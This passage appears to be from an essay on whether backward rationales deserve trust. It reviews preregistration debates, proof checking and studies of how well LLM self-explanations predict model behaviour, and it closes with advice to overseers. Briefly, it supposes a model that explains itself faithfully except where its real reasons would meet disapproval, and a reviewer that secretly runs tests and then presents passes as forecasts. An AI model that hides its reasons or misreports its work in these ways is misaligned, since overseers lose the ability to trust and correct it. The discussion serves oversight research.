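Preregistration can work only if researchers follow the plan and publish the failures. Choi reports that departures from registered plans are common, and cites an estimate by Ensinck and Lakens that close to half of the preregistrations in one large archive remain unpublished. Protzko and colleagues credited preregistration and other careful practices with producing highly replicable findings. Critics pointed out that the team had not preregistered that claim, and the paper was later retracted.

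The evidence is better for a stricter version called Registered Reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results. These studies report positive results less often than ordinary studies do. Choi repeats an argument by Scheel and colleagues that if the format made no difference, ordinary studies would have to be testing true hypotheses more than 90% of the time, with a better than 90% chance of detecting each effect. Both figures are implausibly high. The comparison can't separate the effect of p-hacking from that of journals' reluctance to publish negative results, but a reader of the ordinary literature has reason to worry about both.

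Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* that preregistration doesn't help readers judge how severe a test was in Popper's sense, or in Mayo's sense if researchers may depart from their plans. Some defenders of preregistration disagree, but Rubin seems right. Popper asked whether we would have expected the result without the theory, and a reader can judge that without seeing a plan. Severity in Mayo's sense depends on what the researchers would have done with different data, and a plan they are free to abandon doesn't settle that.

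Researchers can also exploit the choice of which plan to preregister. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* argues that researchers gain most from publishing results that differ from earlier ones, and that small changes in design can change a result. They therefore have a reason to preregister unusual designs, which could fill journals with careful studies that contradict each other. Even if each study honestly reported its only attempt, the field as a whole would have made many attempts.

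Syrjänen thinks critics exaggerate the danger of accommodation, which means fitting a hypothesis to known data. On this view, searching data for patterns does harm only where someone can make a false pattern look plausible. Suppose a psychologist searches a large dataset and finds that people who are more confident in their abilities are also more indecisive. Colleagues would probably dismiss this as a fluke because it conflicts with so much else they know. In a field with few settled theories, a researcher can explain almost any pattern, so more false ones survive. Searching also turns up more real patterns. Having the hypothesis first doesn't guarantee sound work, since a p-hacker also starts from a prediction.

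On this view, the problem is low-quality accommodation, and the remedies are larger samples, open methods and better theories. Rubin, who has written a commentary on Syrjänen's argument, has also defended hypotheses formed after the results are known. Hitzig and Stegenga (2020), in *The Problem of New Evidence*, hold that even p-hacking is only sometimes harmful.

Syrjänen's condition helps to explain why the invented 80% is more believable for hiring than for arithmetic. A manager can make a case for nearly any applicant by presenting decisiveness as leadership or hesitation as good judgement, but there is very little to support the claim that 36 and 59 make 85. The earlier experiments with hints fit this explanation, since models followed wrong hints much more often on common-sense questions than in algebra.

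### Checks that are close to conclusive

Whether someone found the answer or the reasons first matters less as checks improve. The next table still assumes that when the answer is right, a backward rationale passes the check 95% of the time and forward reasoning passes 90% of the time. When the answer is wrong, the backward rationale is always four times as likely to pass. The reader again starts out 60% confident that the answer is right.

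| Chance that a wrong answer passes, backward | Chance that a wrong answer passes, forward | Confidence after a backward rationale | Confidence after forward reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 64% | 87% |
| 40% | 10% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 93% | 98% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The backward writer has the same relative advantage in justifying wrong answers in every row but the last, while the difference in confidence shrinks from 23 percentage points to half a point and then to zero. Mayo's class average belongs in the last row. The proof about odd numbers does too, because a false pattern would have no valid proof.

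The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is an even clearer example. The conjecture concerned rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It said that if such a rule stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another rule of the same kind can undo it. A single rule that meets this condition but sends two different inputs to the same output would refute the conjecture, because nothing could then recover the original input. People found such a rule in three dimensions with the help of the AI model Fable. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

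Readers can judge this counterexample without knowing whether the search began with a conviction that the conjecture was false, or how many candidates failed, because a false counterexample can't pass a correctly done calculation. In contrast, Kish's researchers made their 18 correlations less credible by running 460 tests.

A check that is only very strict doesn't give the same protection. If a wrong answer has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1% after ten thousand independent attempts and 63% after a million. This matters for AI systems because they can easily make very many attempts.

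Most mathematical proofs are much harder to check than a counterexample. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reported that the reason was a sign error, a plus where there should be a minus or the reverse. Three out of 722 is a small share, but one day is not long to look for mistakes. A proof with a wrong sign can read as smoothly as a correct one, so a reader's failure to notice an error is far from conclusive evidence that the proof is correct.

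A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms and results it has already accepted. It would reject a step that works only with the wrong sign. A false statement therefore cannot pass unless the program itself has a fault, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or whether the writer was certain of the theorem beforehand.

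But the program checks the theorem as someone wrote it in the program's formal language, which may not be the theorem they meant. A wrong sign in the statement can turn it into a different theorem, and if that theorem is true, the program will accept a proof of it. Someone could also include an assumption that no number satisfies, such as that n is both even and odd. The program would then accept a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n², or to anything else, because the statement applies to no actual number.

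A writer who keeps adjusting both the statement and the proof until a proof-checking program accepts them can end up with a valid proof of something other than the intended claim. The reader still has to compare the formal statement with that claim, which is usually much less work than checking the proof. The result is easier to trust if someone settled on the statement before looking for a proof.

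### Facts reported by someone who knows the answer

Diagnoses and most scientific claims, unlike proofs, depend on observations, and the person reporting those observations may already know what they are supposed to show. Mayo quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that a theorist who makes a genuine prediction doesn't know the experimental result, but the experimenter knows what the theorist expects.

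Dellsén argues that accommodation can be the safer sign because of this temptation, and he gives some notorious examples. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön invented semiconductor experiments whose results agreed with accepted theory, and his colleagues found out only because different sets of his data contained identical random noise. Andrew Wakefield reported that eight of twelve children had shown symptoms of autism within three days of a vaccination, when only one had.

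The adjustment needn't be deliberate. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by a slight brightening of an electric spark. More than forty French scientists said they had seen the effect too. N-rays don't exist, but Blondlot, at least, seems to have believed in them.

Dellsén puts the argument in a formula for cases where we are unsure of the data. If H is the hypothesis and D the statement that the reported data are accurate, our confidence in H should be

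P(H) = P(H | D) × P(D) + P(H | not D) × P(not D).

Suppose a hypothesis H is 90% likely if the data are accurate and 40% likely if they aren't. If the data came before the hypothesis and we are 98% sure they are accurate, our confidence in H should be 89%. If someone collected the data to test a prediction and we are only 90% sure they are accurate, it should be 85%.

With these figures, the advantage of accommodation is modest, and Dellsén doesn't claim that it always outweighs the advantages of prediction. He thinks that in most cases each has some advantage and it is hard to tell which is greater. The advantage of accommodation also disappears when readers gathered the data themselves, and nearly disappears when others can easily check the data. Rubin and Donkin (2022) similarly give a lower risk of fraud as one reason an unplanned test can be more convincing than a planned one.

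Choi thinks preregistration answers Dellsén. A registered plan does make it harder to leave out inconvenient measurements, as Wakefield did, because readers can see which ones the researchers promised to include. It would have been less useful against Schön, who could have registered a plan and then invented the results.

Dellsén's argument counts against backward rationales. His accommodating scientist has the facts first and fits a hypothesis to them, which in a rationale would be forward reasoning. The writer of a backward rationale has the answer first and then reports the facts, like the scientist who has already made a prediction. A model that has diagnosed an infection and then summarises the patient's chart may favour entries that support the diagnosis, or include a painkiller that the chart doesn't list. The model would have had less opportunity to do this if someone had asked for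 the summary before the diagnosis. A reader who has only the summary should take the order into account.

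## Whether an explanation predicts what the model does next

When a model diagnoses an infection, an overseer can check the patient's chart for facts such as whether the patient took a painkiller, but often has only the model's own explanation of why it chose that diagnosis. The model may have written that explanation to fit a diagnosis it had already made. The overseer can still test the explanation by checking whether it predicts the model's answers to other questions.

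The pupil who answered 85 for 36 plus 59 described adding the columns without carrying the 1. If that explanation is right, the pupil should answer 65 for 27 plus 48, although the correct answer is 75. If the pupil does write 65, that supports the explanation more than the 85 does, because the pupil composed the explanation to fit the 85 and made no use of the second sum.

Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 would do equally well on the second sum, since it predicts 75 and Claude would almost certainly answer 75. We know the explanation is false, and this correct prediction gives us no reason to accept it, because an observer who had never read it would also have expected 75. A useful test therefore has to compare how well an observer predicts the model's answers with and without the explanation. Researchers use *simulatability* to mean how well an observer can predict a model, and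 *counterfactual simulatability* when the observer predicts its answer to a changed version of a question.

Checking whether an explanation predicts what the model does next tests only one kind of faithfulness. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal faithfulness, where the answer depended on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation correctly describes how the model decided. An explanation written after the answer can have explanatory faithfulness but not causal faithfulness.

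Earlier tests of whether models' explanations are faithful gave discouraging results. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) reasoned that a model shouldn't be able to reach its answer without the words it names as important to that answer. Their results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation, and they concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general. Herrewijnen and colleagues think the existing tests don't suit self-explanations. Tests with planted hints also become less informative as newer models stop following the hints.

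### Predicting the answer to a changed case

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including some of the leading ones of early 2026. The questions came from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Each question described a case in a few sentences and offered two answers, such as "heart disease" or "no heart disease".

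The researchers paired most questions with another real record that differed in at most two features, for example a similar patient who was older. Using real records avoids impossible cases. When they tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. For the moral dilemmas, they instead rearranged the people in danger.

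This produced 7,000 pairs of questions. Each model answered both questions in a pair and explained its first answer. Five models then acted as predictors. Each predictor saw the first question, the model's answer to it and the changed question, and predicted how the model would answer the changed one, once without the explanation and once with it.

Let A₀ be the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. The *normalized simulatability gain* is

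gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The denominator is the largest improvement possible, so a score of 1 means the explanations made every guess correct. Zero means they made no difference, and a negative score means the predictors did better without them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, which gives

(0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.275, or about 35%.

The predictors made about a third fewer mistakes when they had GPT-5.2's explanations. Across all 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows some of these models, and its last column gives each model's own accuracy on the six datasets that have correct answers.

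| Model | Guesses right without explanation | Guesses right with explanation | Normalized gain | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 67.2% |

Gemma 3 27B's explanations were as useful for prediction as GPT-5.2's, although Gemma was right only about half the time on questions with two possible answers. So an explanation can help predict a model's next answer without being a reason to believe that answer.

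No explanation could achieve a perfect score, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues asked two of the models the same questions repeatedly and estimated that the highest possible gain was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both scored about 35%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

How much an explanation helps also depends on the reader. Without explanations, the two strongest predictors were right in 78% to 79% of cases, and explanations improved this by about 5 percentage points. The other three started at 65% to 68% and improved by 11 or 12 points. The formula gives gains of about 24% for the strong predictors and 33% to 36% for the weaker ones. The comparison is rough because the strong predictors made far fewer guesses, but it suggests that a capable overseer can work out some of the information in an explanation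 on its own.

### What a model can say about itself that others can't

Perhaps any sensible explanation would have helped. Without one, the predictors overestimated how often a model would change its answer. When the model had kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. With the explanation, this fell to 12% to 20%. A paragraph on which symptoms usually matter in heart disease might have reduced these errors just as much, whoever wrote it.

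Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They compared the three best models from each of five families. The average gain per family ranged from 30.2% to 35.9% with the models' own explanations and from 28.0% to 33.2% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

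The advantage is real but small, since a writer who knew only the question and the answer could have provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Siegel and colleagues suggest how this could happen. If a problem has one natural solution, a competent model will probably use it, and a model that has learned to write explanations people find plausible will probably describe it. The explanation would then be accurate even if the model had no information about its own workings.

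One case from the staff turnover data illustrates the small advantage. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in her thirties, with a degree and a badly paid entry-level sales job, would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there less than three years, and Sonnet's on her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. In a changed version of the case, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed each model's new answer correctly when they used that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when they used the other model's.

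Both explanations fitted the original answer, so nobody could have told from that answer which one described which model. The changed case made it possible to tell, as the covered letters did in Whewell's cipher, because the two explanations implied different answers to it.

Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A model that reasons before it answers could draw on that reasoning when it explains its answer. But the Gemma 3 models don't reason before answering and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest among the five families. This seems to conflict with Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that a model explains an answer without any separate information about how it reached it.

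The two findings can both be right. A model that gives a lot of weight to length of service when it predicts resignations may also tend to mention length of service when it explains them, because the same training produced both tendencies. Its explanations would then predict its answers better than another model's could, even if it could not observe its own processing. Which account is correct makes little difference to an overseer who wants to anticipate the model.

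### When the stated reason fails

Despite the average gain, some explanations fail badly. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. They report how often this happened for ten models, including 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B. The term may be too harsh for some of these cases, since the measure doesn't account for whether the predictors would also have been wrong without the explanation.

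In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can hit a barrier and kill its passengers, who are two male doctors, a male executive and another man, or swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier, and both explained that the car should not actively swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, both models chose to swerve.

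A reader might find nothing wrong with either explanation, because avoiding active harm is a respectable principle and leads to the first answer. It leads to the same answer in the second case, but both models' answers there went against it. The obvious suspicion is that the victims' sex influenced the answers, but each model answered each version only once, and with four deaths either way its choice might have been almost random. Asking each version twenty times would help to separate these possibilities, though a random choice would not follow the stated principle either.

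An explanation can mislead as much by leaving something out as by stating a false principle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It made the opposite prediction for a black, divorced woman with the same job, age and education, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. This example was not typical of the income questions, where changing a person's education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more common but changing their race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues infer that the misleading explanations came mostly from the models' difficulty in describing how they used the relevant facts, not from a hidden social bias.

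Explanations helped much less with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0%, than with diabetes questions, where it was 42.8%. Six of the smaller models had negative scores on the moral dilemmas. The lowest score the researchers mention was −30.4%, for Gemma 3 12B, so anyone predicting its moral choices would have done better to ignore its explanations. The gain was also small on ordinary prose questions about social stereotypes, at 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Most of the main results come from short profiles with a yes-or-no answer, so they may not carry over to open-ended advice or to an agent's actions.

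None of these models had an evident reason to mislead anyone. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its real reasons. Such a model could score very well on average on questions about heart disease and income, but its explanations would fail in the cases an overseer cares about most. To detect this, the overseer would need to test cases that vary the feature its explanations might hide, as swapping the men and women did.

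### When people make the predictions

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested people as well as models. It used yes-or-no questions that need background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and changed them in seven ways. One question was whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. In the changed version, the Oscars had been altered to match the size, shape and weight of real pins.

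Twenty-eight volunteers, most of them regular users of language models, guessed how GPT-4 would answer the changed questions. They guessed first without its explanations, then again on the same questions with the explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

By the formula above, that is a normalized gain of about 5%. It comes from roughly 15 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose much more, though some of that rise may have come from seeing the questions a second time. On these figures, the explanations increased people's feeling that they understood the model far more than their ability to predict it.

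The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation from GPT-4 helped them predict its next answer when it stated a rule that clearly applied to the new question, and misled them when it contained a vivid detail that had no bearing on the new answer. One volunteer first guessed correctly how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers. The volunteer then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded from it that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

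Hong and Roth also had two models make the predictions, and these appeared to gain much more than the volunteers did. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, and about 15 for GPT-4.1, the stronger. But the models, unlike the volunteers, could decline to guess, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer.

Much of the improvement came from models attempting more questions. In one typical comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted 57% of the questions without GPT-4's reasoning and 91% with it. Its accuracy over all the questions rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. The explanations probably helped with the extra questions, since most of the new guesses must have been right. But a model forced to guess would have got some of those right anyway, so the volunteers' results more fairly measure what the explanations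 added.

### Explaining before or after the answer

Mayne and colleagues randomized whether a model gave its explanation or its answer first, and they report the results for both orders together. Their study therefore shows that explanations can predict behaviour, but not whether backward rationales predict it better or worse than others. Many of the models also reasoned before writing either part, so they may have settled on an answer before writing the explanation, even when the explanation came first.

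Hong and Roth compared the two orders directly by telling the models either to reason step by step and then answer, or to answer and then justify the answer. Reasoning raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by an average of 30.2 percentage points, and justifications raised it by 31.5. For the stronger predictor, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. Justifications helped slightly more in both cases, but differences of about one point mean little when the gain varied by 10 points or more with the type of question.

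Siegel and colleagues made the same comparison across 75 models with a different test. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and noted whether the model's answer changed. If it did, a faithful explanation should mention the new word. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, was asked whether a description implied that an older man sweeping the ground was outdoors. At first it was almost certain that the description didn't settle the question. After the researchers described a nearby building as "greyish", it became 94% confident that the man was outdoors, but its explanation mentioned the sweeping and not the colour.

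If this test only checked whether explanations mentioned the influential words, a model could pass by copying the whole question into its explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also counted mentions of inserted words that had made no difference, and gave credit only when explanations mentioned the influential words more often than those. Copying wouldn't help in the prediction test either, because the predictor already has the question. By all their measures, larger models gave more faithful explanations, but explaining before answering didn't make the explanations more faithful and typically didn't make the answers more accurate.

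These results are evidence against the idea that an explanation describes a model better just because it appears before the answer. They are weaker evidence about real forward reasoning, because both studies used questions of general knowledge, common sense or simple inference. The experiments on early answers suggest that models often arrive at an answer to such questions before writing any reasoning. If that happened here, the researchers were comparing two backward rationales that differed only in placement. A better comparison would use problems that the model cannot solve without writing out the steps.

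Asking for the explanation first can also change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a request to explain may influence how a model reaches its answer, since such requests affect its accuracy. An explanation might then correctly describe what the model does when it has to explain itself, but not when it is asked only for the answer. An overseer who tests an explanation on changed cases should therefore ask the questions in the same form that will be used in practice.

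For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues also compared predictions based on the explanation written for the user with predictions based on the chain of thought that came before it. The explanations consistently led to better predictions, even though the chain of thought could have helped to produce the answer. The explanations were also much shorter, at 135 words on average compared with 722, and the prompt had asked the models to discuss how each piece of information influenced the decision. The chain of thought may have contained the same information, but the predictors had to find it among several hundred words of working.

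## When an overseer should give weight to a backward rationale

Suppose an AI reviewer approves a change to a payment program. When the engineer in charge asks why, the reviewer says that the change affects only how dates appear on receipts, and that no other part of the program uses the altered code. The engineer might want to know whether the approval was right, why the reviewer gave it, or how the reviewer will treat other changes. The same explanation can help answer one of these questions but not another.

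To find out whether the approval was right, the engineer can search the program for other uses of the altered code. If there are none, the explanation is a good argument for the change, even if the reviewer thought of it afterwards. But the reviewer may have approved the change because it was short and came from an experienced programmer. In that case the explanation would still be right about the program, but it would not give the reviewer's actual reason, and it would mislead an engineer who wanted to predict the reviewer's next decision. If the same programmer submits a short change to how the program rounds amounts of money, the engineer will expect the reviewer to look for other code that depends on the rounding, but the reviewer may approve the change without looking.

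An explanation can also help with prediction without supporting the answer, as Gemma 3 27B's explanations did.

Readers easily confuse these needs. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people whether an explanation had helped them understand how the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 reached its answer. People who saw R1's own reasoning found it helpful 56.5% of the time, while those who saw an argument for the answer written afterwards by a different model found it helpful 83.0% of the time. The second model could not see R1's workings, so readers seem to have taken a clear case for the answer as an account of how R1 reached it.

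An engineer who wants to know why the reviewer approved, or what it will do next, should test the explanation on altered cases. The questions below are mainly about whether the answer is right.

### What to ask, and in what order

The order puts first the check that can make the others unnecessary.

| Question | What the result changes |
|---|---|
| Can the overseer check every step? | If every step holds, it no longer matters when the writer thought of it. If some steps are beyond checking, the remaining questions apply to those. |
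| Do the premises have support apart from the answer? | A premise with its own support can raise confidence. One inferred from the answer can't. |
| How many rationales did the writer try? | A single attempt keeps its full weight. One success among many hidden attempts is worth very little. |
| Does an equally good rationale exist for the opposite answer? | If so, confidence stays where it was. If the best opposing case is clearly worse, the rationale deserves more weight. |
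| Do fresh runs that have not seen the answer reach it? | Agreement is modest evidence for the answer. Disagreement is a reason to look again. |
| What new result does the rationale forecast? | A success that would be unlikely if the answer were wrong can raise confidence a lot, and a failure can lower it sharply. |

People often believe they have checked the steps when they haven't. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one argument about whether the behaviour in a short illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. Most of the arguments contained a planted flaw. About 69% of readers noticed a contradiction and 66% an invented detail, but only 39% a missing step. Even the 39% overstates how well readers detected missing steps, since 15.5% reported an error in arguments with no planted flaw. Confident wording made readers less likely to report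 an error, though it hardly changed how far they agreed with the verdict.

Moral scenarios make this a hard test, but missing steps are a particular danger in backward rationales because a writer who already has the answer can leave out whatever doesn't fit. The engineer could confirm every sentence of the reviewer's explanation and still not learn that a monthly tax report reads its dates from the receipts.

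Outside support for the premises matters because a premise that rests on the answer is supported only if the answer is right, as with the painkiller. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to make models' justifications more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding new information helped, such as a comparison with other attempts at the same mathematics problem or the result of a fact check. Rewording the justifications didn't help, nor did adding expressions of confidence that matched the model's real accuracy.

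An overseer can more easily find out how many arguments an AI system tried than how many a person tried. A developer can log every draft a model writes and show the overseer the total, but nobody can count the arguments a manager considered and dropped overnight.

An overseer can ask a model to argue for the opposite answer with equal effort, then judge both cases by the same standard. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did something similar while preparing an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. For each of 12 hard factual questions with two possible answers, they asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong one was. It gave an explanation every time. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory, and none of the others were. In one, ChatGPT claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans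 live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes about half. Readers who saw the explanations without sources rated the two kinds almost identically as justifications, at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

Fresh runs remove the influence of the known answer, but not the mistakes that a model makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to the same question. For most graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts. On those questions, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement was correlated with correctness for every model and test Ding examined, but never strongly.

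Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much repeated runs add when models estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Let ρ be the share of the variation in a model's errors that comes from repeating the same mistake on the same question. Then N runs are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the typical model of the 15 they tested, ρ was 0.906, so thirty runs were worth about 1.1. These were fairly small open models, and a model doing arithmetic may repeat itself for the better reason that it is right.

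Asking different models helps less than one might hope because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. So approval from five fresh reviewers should not greatly reassure the engineer. But if most of them reject the change, the first reviewer's explanation probably left out something they noticed.

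A forecast helps only to the extent that the result is new. Software tests, like Pizzochero and Ratti's tissue images, can be more or less new. If a test closely resembles one the program has already passed, its result is barely new.

### The software change in figures

Suppose that 70% of the changes the reviewer approves turn out to be safe. Its later explanation passes the engineer's inspection 95% of the time if the change is safe and 80% of the time if it is unsafe. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of those rates gives

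70/30 × 95/80 = 2.77 to 1,

so an explanation that passes should raise the engineer's confidence from 70% to 73%.

If the change affects only receipts, old records should still load and a payment on 29 February should still go through. The engineer tests both. A safe change passes each test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes each 30% of the time. If both tests pass and they are independent, the odds become

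2.77 × (95/30)² = 27.8 to 1,

or about 97%. Independent here means that once we know whether the change is safe, the result of one test tells us nothing more about the other.

| What the engineer learns after the explanation passes inspection | Confidence that the change is safe |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 73% |
| One test passes | 90% |
| Two independent tests pass | 97% |
| Two tests pass, but the second always repeats the first | 90% |
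| Two tests pass, and the second repeats the first for half of all changes | 93% |
| One independent test passes and the other fails | 39% |
| Two tests pass, but 90% of unsafe changes would pass each | 76% |

Nearly all of the rise in the engineer's confidence comes from the tests. Two independent passes would have raised it from 70% to 96% without any explanation. The explanation was useful mainly because it suggested what to test.

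Tests can easily fail to be independent. Loading an old record and taking a leap-day payment, for example, may both depend on the same few lines that read dates. A fault elsewhere in the program that escaped one test would then escape the other. This can change the engineer's decision. If an unsafe change would do twenty times as much harm as a safe one does good, the engineer should approve the change only if the probability that it is safe is above 20/21, or about 95%. Two independent tests would justify approval because they put that probability at 97%, but it is only 93% when the tests overlap this much.

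The figures also depend on the reviewer not knowing the results in advance. Suppose it had secretly run twelve independent tests, then "forecast" that two of the passing ones would pass. Even an unsafe change would pass at least two of them about 91% of the time, so the engineer's confidence should be only about 75%.

*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) analyzes a hypothetical murder case, closely based on a real one in California, in which it also matters what the defendant knew when he gave his account. Police catch him running from a park with the victim's blood on his clothes. He says that he only witnessed the killing and that the killer was Samoan. About 1% of the local population is Samoan. A laboratory finds other blood at the scene with a DNA profile about 300 times more likely in a Samoan person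 than in someone from another group. Mortera and Thompson estimate a 36% probability that the defendant is guilty if he said the killer was Samoan without knowing about the DNA report. If he knew, the probability is over 90%, because a guilty man would have had a strong reason to make up that story.

The exact percentages depend on probabilities that Mortera and Thompson chose by judgement. The example also shows that order is sometimes irrelevant, since the blood on the defendant's clothes counts against him equally no matter when someone proposed a theory about it. They conclude that order matters when it changes how likely someone would be to say or report something if each theory were true.

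### What explanations do to people's judgement

A fluent explanation may make a reader far more confident than the three percentage points in the example would justify. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 adults, using explanations from ChatGPT. These were backward rationales, since the model had been given each answer and argued for it. Explanations without sources raised people's agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

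Links to sources, without an explanation, worked better. They raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%, even though people clicked a link in only about 28% of cases. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation on science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school but mostly couldn't solve the problems, and half of the AI system's answers were wrong.

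| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

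They describe the one-sided arguments and the reasoning as "persuasive but not informative". But in their figures, the one-sided argument increased people's acceptance of right answers more than their acceptance of wrong ones, so on balance they judged slightly better. Only the arguments for and against clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers while increasing acceptance of right ones. These were also written after the answer, which suggests that one-sidedness did more harm than writing the argument afterward. With 25 people in each group, though, differences of four or five points could easily be due to chance.

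Explanations seem to help least when readers can already judge the answer. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students to mark answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. That study was tiny. In a larger comparison with AI raters, more accurate models tended to write justifications that were less useful for catching their errors, mostly when their answers were wrong.

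*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs and specifications. Written explanations made people's decisions more accurate overall because people followed the advice more, not because they got better at telling right advice from wrong. Some participants could also see whether the assessments from the photographs and the specifications agreed. People followed the advice more when the two agreed, although the researchers had arranged for it to be right 75% of the time in either case. An overseer could make the same mistake when several fresh runs match.

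The content of an explanation matters. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested fact-checking explanations that identified the relevant evidence and described how each part bore on the verdict. People who read them relied on wrong advice no more than people who had no explanation. But readers don't always look for the right things. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quotations and words shared with the question were good predictors of which explanation quiz players would choose, but coherence and a proper understanding of the question were better signs that the answer was right.

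*Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?* (Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado, 2023) tested whether people care when a rationale was written, which none of the above shows. The study gave 101 people a story about two doctors who hear the same patient's symptoms. The first diagnoses an invented disease called Ebrosis and correctly predicts which three of twenty routine tests will be positive. The second sees the test results before diagnosing a different invented disease, Morinus.

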